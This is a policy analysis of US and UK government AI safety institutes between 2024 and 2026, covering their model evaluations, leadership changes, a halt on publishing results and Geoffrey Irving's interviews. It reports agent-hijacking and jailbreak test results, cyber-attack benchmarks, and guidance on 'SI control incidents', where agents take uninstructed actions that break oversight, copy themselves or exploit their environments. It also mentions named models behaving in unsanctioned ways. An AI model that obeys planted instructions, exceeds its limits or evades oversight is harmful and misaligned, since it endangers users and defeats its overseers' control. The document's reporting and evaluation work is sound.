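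Publishing *Lessons from a Chimp* under the institute's name is good evidence that its scientists could disagree in public about a major risk. But they were disagreeing with other scientists about method. Kyle had told Parliament only that such risks were uncertain and too serious to ignore, and the paper contradicts neither point. It did not test political tolerance in the way that a paper arguing the government's AI policy was reckless would have.

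### The US institute moves from American models to Chinese ones

US AISI published a vision document in May 2024 that set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, to spread its practices, and to support institutions and coordination around it. The document treated safety as a condition for innovation, and the dangers it covered included threats to individual rights as well as to national security. The word "safety" appears in all three goals but in none of the six tasks on NIST's present page for the institute.

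The choice of models to report on changed even more clearly.

| Published | Models under test | Developer's country | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | US AISI with UK AISI |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | US AISI with UK AISI |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | CAISI |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | China | CAISI |
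| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | China | CAISI with UK AISI |

Both 2024 reports are about American models that the institutes had tested before release, while all five later reports are about Chinese models, which they compare with American ones.

Political direction explains much of this, because the White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Access is also a factor, since CAISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight Chinese model, while an American company that lends an unreleased model may expect the results to stay private. CAISI may have tested many American models during these months, but the public would still have seen a series of reports in which only the Chinese models had problems.

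### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model matched V3.1's performance and cost 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini.

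The gaps were much larger in two of the security tests. The hijacking test measured how often AI agents obeyed instructions that an attacker had planted in a user's messages or files. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on passwords. In the other test, which used a common "jailbreak" to get round the models' refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

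CAISI also tested for political slant and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the underlying rates as 5% to 12% for DeepSeek and 2% to 3% for the American models.

The announcement opened with a political statement from Howard Lutnick, who credited "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" to President Trump's plan, said "American AI dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

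### The dispute over the DeepSeek report

Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he argued that the report contained no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft, and that the government was using fear to keep control of the technology.

Hartford is right that CAISI reported no backdoor. But CAISI's main security claim was that outsiders could easily take over DeepSeek's agents, which can be true even if the model's makers meant no harm. A company about to connect an agent to its email would want to know about a twelvefold difference, whoever published it. Axios quoted one supporter who thought the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

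The objection has more force against the framing. Lutnick drew a conclusion about "foreign AI" from tests of a single Chinese company's models. CAISI also overgeneralized in its summary, claiming in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models" when the figure beneath it comes from one American model. In its political test, CAISI measured how often models repeat Beijing's version of disputed events, as the White House had instructed. It ran no matching test for Washington's version, so the results give a one-sided picture even if the scoring was fair.

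Ted Budd, a Republican senator, valued the reports for their effect on the market. In June 2026 he asked the White House to let CAISI go on publishing, and praised its work for helping developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Budd, 2026). An evaluation can serve American industrial policy and still be accurate, but its usefulness to that policy helps explain why CAISI published these results and not others.

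### What CAISI found when DeepSeek was cheaper

CAISI's later reports provide a good test of Hartford's charge, because some of the new results favoured the Chinese models.

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking repeated the political test with a larger set of questions. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. The report's tables also show that Kimi scored 93.1% on a mathematics contest, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5, and 40% on the harder cyber benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. The text emphasizes how far Kimi trailed the leading American models.

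In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

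On the resulting scale, a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high.

The lag is about two months on DeepSeek's own figures, and the difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. The models were close in mathematics, where DeepSeek scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99% on one contest. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had a sound reason to use PortBench, because DeepSeek could not have trained on its tasks. CAISI also committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It still had to choose which abilities to test, and a different set of tests would have given a different lag.

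The cost comparison had the opposite result from the one in 2025. The only American model CAISI found with similar ability and price was GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI listed this among its key findings.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) also reports mixed results for an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. It records that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

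CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai applies to its online service, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their filters switched on. CAISI warned that testing Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison makes sense for someone who plans to download the model, but less so for someone who would use it through Z.ai's website.

CAISI's tone had changed by this point. It used "probably" at least five times about GLM-5.2 but never in its 2025 announcement about DeepSeek. New authors or better statistical habits could explain the hedging. None of the three 2026 reports includes a quotation from Lutnick or a score for Communist Party narratives, although the Action Plan included a request for research on Chinese censorship. CAISI's choice of Chinese subjects was still political throughout, but the later reports make it hard to argue that it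 was writing propaganda, since a propagandist would be unlikely to publicize that DeepSeek was cheaper.

### Two reports after the June 2026 halt

Press reports in early June 2026 described an order to CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both came out after that. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it must have come out later than its date. NIST released the report on the joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model, and updated the report on 12 August. Both known exceptions to the halt concern Chinese models.

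*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

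The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

The text describes Kimi K3 four times as performing "significantly below" the leading models. It also concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if instructed to and given network access, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it during the tests. Moonshot AI planned to make the model free to download within days. A headline about either the performance gap or the attack capability would have been accurate, and the institutes led with the American advantage.

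Earlier that month, UK AISI had presented similar evidence as a comparison between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. It emphasised that the gap in cyber skills had narrowed to between four and seven months. It added that the narrowing didn't predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The two institutes' estimates agree well. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. That gap is at the bottom of the British range. CAISI estimated a longer lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that estimate covers five subjects rather than cyber skills alone. The two governments had different priorities and emphasized different aspects of the results, but their measurements were compatible, which suggests that political influence was weakest in the scoring.

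### "SI" replaces "AI" in NIST's drafts

The effect of Trump's September 2026 naming order is the easiest change to trace. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on what to do when AI systems fail or come under attack. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), use "AI", the standard term at the time. NIST's November report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), renames the event the "NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management". It describes more than 400 participants discussing "super intelligence (SI) incidents", though they probably did not hear that phrase at the workshop.

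The numbering of documents also changed. Early in 2026 CAISI asked for comments on a draft numbered NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says would improve "AI evaluations". The comparable draft of 24 November is numbered SP 2400-801. The same office, under its new name, announced it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

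NIST's guide to attacks on machine-learning systems is the closest match because it is a new edition of an older publication. The earlier editions belonged to the "NIST AI 100-2" series and carried the label "Trustworthy and Responsible AI". The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is numbered SP 2400-102. Its abstract uses "SI systems" three times and never uses "AI", though "artificial intelligence" remains in the keywords. Xander Davies of UK AISI is a co-author, so a British official, whom the order doesn't bind, has put his name to a document that uses the US government's terminology.

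The risks in the guide are still those that engineers would recognise, such as poisoned training data and stolen private information. NIST (2026) announced the guide as consistent with the research literature on such attacks, where the systems are still called AI. The switch from "AI" to "SI" is also incomplete, as NIST's list of updates includes both a draft on "Using Artificial Intelligence" for cybersecurity reporting and one on "SI-driven uplift".

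Similarly, NIST's 2026 notice *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding a network of government testing bodies in November 2024, when the office was still called US AISI. The notice may simply follow the usual practice of using an organisation's current name, but a reader would not learn from it that an "AI Safety Institute" had ever existed.

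### Loss of control becomes an "SI control incident"

The autumn 2026 documents also change in substance. In October the US institute, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, covering what to do when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. Moving money without authority, contacting outsiders or misusing physical machinery would qualify. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident.

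Under the voluntary guidance, companies should give agents only the access they need, watch for channels through which a model could copy itself, and assume that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. They should also rehearse shutting agents down, work with independent auditors, notify the government after an incident and share information with the public. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the guidance as the federal government's most detailed on securing the closed environments in which companies test models.

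Lutnick's 2025 list of tasks did not include loss of control. Sixteen months later, under the same president and commerce secretary, his institute had a formal definition of it and a plan for dealing with it. By October 2026 agents had demonstrated the risk, including in UK AISI's own tests, so the phrase "demonstrable risks", which had seemed a possible obstacle to this kind of work, no longer was one. The institute also continued its work on weapons. That month the company Scale published DualChem, a test of how risky models are in chemistry, through a partnership with the institute (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

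By the end of 2026, British and American officials were describing much the same danger, which UK AISI called "unsanctioned" behaviour and the American agencies called "uninstructed" actions. In their posts, British officials named the models that misbehaved, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, both American. American officials defined the problem in their guidance and advised companies on how to handle it, but didn't identify any company's model in their definitions and examples.

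## Decisions about people and reports

Officials learn how much they can safely say partly from what happens to their colleagues. Between February 2025 and July 2026, three people left or lost the top job at the US institute, one of them within days. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its test results. Officials explained some of these decisions in public, but the only accounts of others come from anonymous sources.

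### Departures and threatened layoffs in early 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. She had held the post for a year and overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In the LinkedIn post announcing her departure, quoted in Fortune (2025), she wrote that no other group in the federal government could match the institute's technical skill. Directors who take office under one president often leave under the next, so her exit is weak evidence that anyone punished her for her views.

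NIST had no permanent head either, because its director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute. Staff at both organisations also had reason to fear for their jobs. On 20 February Fortune reported concern about layoffs, and quoted a critic who called US AISI "the only office protecting us against catastrophe". The institute was only 15 months old and nearly everyone there was a recent recruit, so job cuts that started with recent recruits would threaten most of its staff. Such cuts wouldn't depend on anyone's opinions about AI, but the threat still gave staff a reason to be careful.

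Nobody from the institute joined the American delegation to the Paris AI summit that month. Vice President JD Vance did not want to talk about AI safety there, so the administration had little use for its safety testers. Their absence is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of how it treated people who disagreed with it.

### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. By most accounts, he held the job for four days. Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

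*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the account closest to the department's. Sources told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department selected Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction, but didn't explain why.

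The Washington Post gave a more specific explanation. According to the trade publication MeriTalk's summary, Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press article, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), simply describes the director as "hired and then fired within days".

These accounts agree that Burns lost the post almost at once, but differ on whether he had really started and whether the decision came from Commerce or the White House. The department's statement is compatible with the Post's explanation. The timing makes that explanation plausible, because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". It seems odd that the White House had to find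 out where Burns used to work, but Commerce may have known and not passed that on.

The government was willing to use an Anthropic model and test the company's products, but apparently not to let a former employee run the tests. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given to only about 40 organisations. CAISI also kept its own testing agreement with the company.

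If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of an association and not because of anything he had said about AI risk. That might not reassure his would-be colleagues, since a researcher can't hide a previous employer as easily as an opinion. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models learned to do it at the companies that build them, and Anthropic is the company most closely identified with warnings about AI. Routinely rejecting its former staff would exclude many candidates who worry about AI risk, even if nobody at the White House asked about their views.

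### Chris Fall's three months

Fall resigned on 20 July, about three months after taking over, and a Commerce spokesperson confirmed it the same day. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed Commerce official says Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had spent several weeks reviewing possible successors.

This is possible, but it doesn't fit easily with the department's statement in April. The department then presented Fall as CAISI's "next Director", with the scientific leadership America needed, and did not suggest that he was filling in. Or Raman, who took office on 30 June, may have wanted to choose his own director. The department expected to name one within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

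Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports Fall's resignation alongside a dispute over Anthropic's new models. The Commerce Department had restricted the models' export because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This account of the researchers' opinion comes from the company they were testing. Mitchell reports no connection between the dispute and Fall's resignation.

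The departure left CAISI without a full-time leader. Raman became acting director while also running NIST and its many other laboratories. Researchers who wanted to publish an awkward result now had nobody whose main job was to argue for it.

### The May 2026 agreements and the missing web page

On 5 May, soon after Fall's appointment, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing. Companies often supply versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Specialists from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

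In a rare disclosure of the institute's output, the announcement also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. By then the institute had published reports on particular models only five times, including the two in 2024, so the public was seeing at most an eighth of the work even before anyone ordered a halt.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements in 2024. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the agreements continued under updated terms. NIST said the institute had renegotiated them to reflect Howard Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

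The announcement disappeared within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reports that when Reuters followed the link on 11 May, it found the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page". The link later led to CAISI's general website. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House responded to Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* adds that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but were not told why.

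Reuters saw for itself that the page was gone, but the public still doesn't know who ordered the removal. The removal didn't end the agreements. In July, Quartz (2026) still listed all three companies among those whose unreleased models CAISI tested.

This decision may have confused staff more than any of the others. The page contained no alarming finding and no criticism of the president, and it quoted Fall praising "independent, rigorous measurement science". If a page like that could disappear without a reason, staff had little way to predict what else might cause trouble.

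### Who should test the models?

The Next Web describes a struggle between three groups at the time, which one participant called a "knife fight". The Commerce Department wanted a civilian office, CAISI, to test new models in partnership with companies. National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do the testing, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, proposed a large evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The third group thought that almost any oversight would slow American companies down.

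The Commerce Department argued that companies would be less willing to volunteer their models to intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. The security officials pointed to Mythos, which had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in widely used software. They argued that people who handle cyber weapons should be responsible for a model with that ability.

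Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that would have settled part of the dispute. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and set up a framework for evaluating models before release. He cancelled the ceremony at the last minute, saying he worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

The order he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, gave the leading role to other agencies. As Budd explains in his letter to the White House, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to create a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber abilities. They would also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

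Companies can choose whether to take part. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a summary for members of Congress, stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing. Companies that join give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release; an earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days.

The NSA has an obvious claim to this work because of its national security role. CISA was in a weaker position because the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that criticised the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

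### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause was to last while the government implemented the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

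The reported motive was fear that people would misuse advanced models for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The White House didn't confirm or deny the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

Cairncross doesn't work for the Commerce Department, so it isn't obvious why CAISI would take orders from him. One possible explanation is that Lutnick reportedly invited him and Kratsios to help manage the institute. The invitation would date from around April, the month Burns was removed. According to Reuters in October, The Information's source was a senior Commerce official, who had some reason to present the arrangement as Lutnick's idea rather than something the White House had imposed on him.

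Rivalry among officials may explain the timing just as well as concern about security. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross was clashing with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Officials fighting over a new testing process have a motive to silence the researchers behind the existing one, whatever those researchers believe about AI.

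The instruction has never been made public, so its exact scope is uncertain. It evidently allowed exceptions, since the reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. It also lasted longer than its stated purpose seemed to require. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August, but in November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research. The institute published some technical guidance that autumn, so the halt seems to have applied to test results rather than to everything it wrote.

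### Questions from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He copied in Lutnick but did not address the letter to him, although CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, which suggests that Budd thought the White House had made the decision. He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the field. He also accepted much of the case for caution, including the danger that adversaries would steal American technology or tamper with models' training data. He proposed that the NSA and CAISI work together.

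Senator Ted Budd's request was mild. In his letter, he asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible". An administration that wanted to keep everything classified could have agreed to that without changing anything. The press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), makes the request sound like a demand.

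Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, was blunter. On 13 August he asked Lutnick to provide, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for removing Burns and Fall, taking down the page about the agreements and blocking CAISI's reports. He is inconsistent about Fall, writing in one paragraph that Fall "resigned" and in another, relying on press reports, that Fall was "ousted".

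Khanna, a Democrat, complained mainly that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda in Chinese models, even though the Trump administration had called for them in its AI Action Plan. He also quoted the July finding that Kimi K3's safeguards were ineffective, which he could use against the department only because CAISI had published it.

The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, but Budd's letter shows that at least one Republican was asking in June. Neither Budd nor Khanna could compel an answer alone, and Khanna's party was in the minority. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, also asked for more money and support for the institute, so it had allies in both parties and in the industry.

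### How strong is the case for secrecy?

A report that a certain model can break into well-defended networks is useful to defenders, but attackers can also learn from it which model is worth stealing or tricking into misbehaviour. Rival governments can use it to help judge how far ahead American companies are. The risk is greater when testers used a version without safeguards, because the results describe what an attacker could do after stealing the model.

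But CAISI already had ways to limit this danger. It could run the most sensitive tests in classified environments, and a public report can give a success rate without explaining how the attack worked, as the Kimi K3 report did. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold methods and perhaps some scores, but a much weaker reason to withhold whole reports.

The exceptions are also hard to explain on security grounds alone. Attackers can download Kimi K3 and remove any protection it has, so a report on its hacking abilities is at least as useful to them as one on a closed American model. An official could reasonably reply that outsiders will test a downloadable model anyway, and that secrecy only helps with models few people can access. But the effect of this distinction was that the institute's only new reports showed Chinese models trailing American ones.

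The British experience is the best evidence that a complete halt wasn't necessary. UK AISI tests many of the same American models and kept publishing results every few weeks through the summer, including findings about the models' dangerous behaviour. If publishing such results were as harmful as the American officials feared, UK AISI would already have been causing that harm. In July it also announced that it would give Kimi K3 the same cyber tests as other open models once Moonshot AI released the weights.

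Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Critics of the DeepSeek evaluation could argue about which models CAISI had compared and what it had left out, but nobody without a security clearance can do that with a classified benchmark. Without published work, it is also hard to tell whether the institute is any good. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI's researchers may have found fewer, or they may have reported theirs privately, and Congress has to set the institute's budget without knowing which.

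The halt could hide evidence that a model was dangerous or evidence that its safeguards worked, so it didn't favour either side in the argument about AI risk. Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public with extra guardrails the same week that the Journal reported the instruction. Customers might have wanted an independent opinion on those guardrails, and a good result would have helped Anthropic. The company could choose its own wording when it later described what CAISI's researchers thought of its safeguards.

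### A testing framework the public can't read

The rules for the new process were also secret. Tucker (2026) reported in early August that many details of the process remained confidential, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. The White House finished its voluntary framework that month but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then wrote to the group and declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

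The government could reasonably keep parts of such a framework secret. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to do well on them, and one that knew the threshold for a "covered" model might design its model to fall just below it. But the government could publish the companies' obligations, the agencies' roles and the rules for releasing results without revealing the test questions. Publishing these parts would also tell researchers what they may say about their findings.

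### Reporting to the White House

According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that the plan to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The official said these problems had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. That month Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy across the government, and the people who had wanted intelligence agencies to lead the testing were gaining influence.

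The two former officials who described the informal reporting line to the Associated Press in November wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. This is indirect but closely relevant evidence of what officials feel able to say, because people who knew the institute thought that disclosing a fairly mundane fact about its reporting lines could get someone into trouble. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

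Critics worry that the arrangement threatens the institute's independence. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official could phone to ask for a softer conclusion, leaving no written order for anyone to challenge. NIST's ban on political interference would do little to prevent this, because NIST can't discipline White House officials.

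Others think the institute could gain from being closer to the president. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. If its researchers could brief the people who decide on export controls and emergency measures, their findings might affect policy within days. A president who relied on the researchers would also have a reason to fund them properly.

An adviser may gain influence by giving up the right to speak in public and speaking frankly in private instead. By November, though, the loss of a public voice was easier to see than the gain in influence. The institute had stopped publishing evaluations, and its budget was still small.

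### Appointments and delays in Britain

UK AISI is also close to the head of government, and its staff haven't had to give up publishing in return. Andy Burnham's government announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in a published document, so MPs and journalists could see who had taken charge. Among the reasons for the institute's influence, Transformer cites Jade Leung's double role as its technology chief and the prime minister's adviser, and the appointment of a former chief AI officer from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

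The changes of prime minister in 2024 and 2026 didn't bring a change of leadership like Washington's. Ian Hogarth became the institute's chair under a Conservative government and was still there in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. Leung kept both her jobs when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, and became vice-chair when she left them. A UK AISI researcher could reasonably conclude that working for one prime minister doesn't ruin a career under the next. Leung's case is weaker evidence for this than Hogarth's, because Starmer and Burnham belong to the same party.

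These appointments are near the top, but ministers could put pressure on junior staff without attracting much attention. If a manager decided not to renew a specialist's fixed-term contract because the specialist had annoyed a minister, outsiders could not tell the decision from an ordinary end of contract. They would find it just as hard to notice if ministers held back a report that nobody had announced. The American page about the testing agreements drew attention only because CAISI had already published it.

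The best-documented British delay involved access to officials rather than a report. In summer 2026, the Business and Trade Committee waited for a meeting with the institute and was then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. The institute was moving between departments that summer and the prime minister was changing, which could explain a slow answer but explains the choice of date less well.

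The clearest political obstacle to UK AISI's work in 2026 was the White House's reported request that companies withhold new models from the institute. British researchers can't publish findings about a model they haven't seen, so even a 17-day interruption showed that an American official could delay a British report without ordering anyone in Britain to do so.

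## What current and former officials report

Geoffrey Irving gave two long interviews about AI risk in 2026, the first as chief scientist of UK AISI and the second after leaving. Few officials have spoken at such length both in and out of office, so comparing the two interviews is the most direct way to see what an AI researcher can't say while working for a government. Surveys of government scientists include thousands more people, but they cover agencies that work on areas such as medicines, wildlife and air pollution.

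### Geoffrey Irving in office and afterwards

The first interview, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026), came out on 1 March on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Irving discussed the AI companies' safety plans in terms of "nines" of reliability, where one nine is 90%, two nines are 99%, and so on. He said current methods wouldn't provide many nines and might all fail for the same reason. The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether this implied at least a 10% chance of doom. Irving declined to answer, saying he didn't put numbers on things "as a civil servant". He also declined to give dates for future AI or to go into detail about American politics or collaboration with China.

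By the second interview, recorded on 29 June (Reed, 2026), Irving had cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align superintelligence. The interviewer, Tom Reed, had also worked at UK AISI, mostly on testing models before release. The transcript is on the website of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. When Reed asked when the right time to slow down AI development would be, Irving answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would put the right moment in the past.

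| Subject | March 2026, as chief scientist | June 2026, after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| When very powerful AI will arrive | Fast progress is a serious possibility; no dates | Superintelligence most likely in two to three years, though it could take ten |
| Whether the companies' safety plans will work | Perhaps, but nobody could be confident until afterwards | Perhaps, but "very dicey" |
| Whether anyone can solve alignment | Fairly optimistic, given enough time | Some hope, but very little time |
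| Slowing development | Models misbehaved in 2025, and the world mostly kept training stronger ones | Governments should try temporary pauses and a treaty |
| China | Declined to comment in detail | A slowdown might need the agreement of people in China |

Irving's scientific judgements hardly changed after he left, but he began to say how soon he expected superintelligence and what he wanted governments to do about it. Listeners in March could already tell that he was worried.

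The difference may have other causes. AI improved between March and June, and the two hosts asked different questions. Irving also now helps run an organisation that needs staff and money, which gives him a motive to stress how urgent its work is. But he told Labenz that his job was why he wouldn't give a number. And if he believed in June that the time to slow down had passed, he may well have believed it in March, though the interviews don't prove this.

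In March, Irving also told The Cognitive Revolution that UK AISI answered to politicians, adjusted to ministers' priorities and was not formally insulated from politics. He added that both the Conservative and Labour governments had supported it well, so it could do the work it thought important. He was still a serving official and could hardly have said in public that ministers were obstructing its work, so his remarks after leaving are better evidence.

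Irving's remarks to 80,000 Hours were also favourable. He said that the institute had been less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when he joined, and that he had left for family reasons. He thought many safety researchers at AI companies should quit and join governments. He probably would not have recommended the work so warmly if he had watched ministers suppress evidence. But Irving was one of the institute's most senior scientists, and a junior evaluator on a fixed-term contract may have had a different experience.

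### What other UK AISI staff have said

While in office, Irving had also called coordination "important and under-resourced" in *Why I joined AISI*, a recruitment piece on the institute's website. He told TIME that AI labs couldn't easily put safety above economic pressure even if they wanted to. He made both statements as a government scientist, which shows that a serving official could publicly describe commercial competition as an obstacle to safety. His later call for a slowdown follows naturally from that view.

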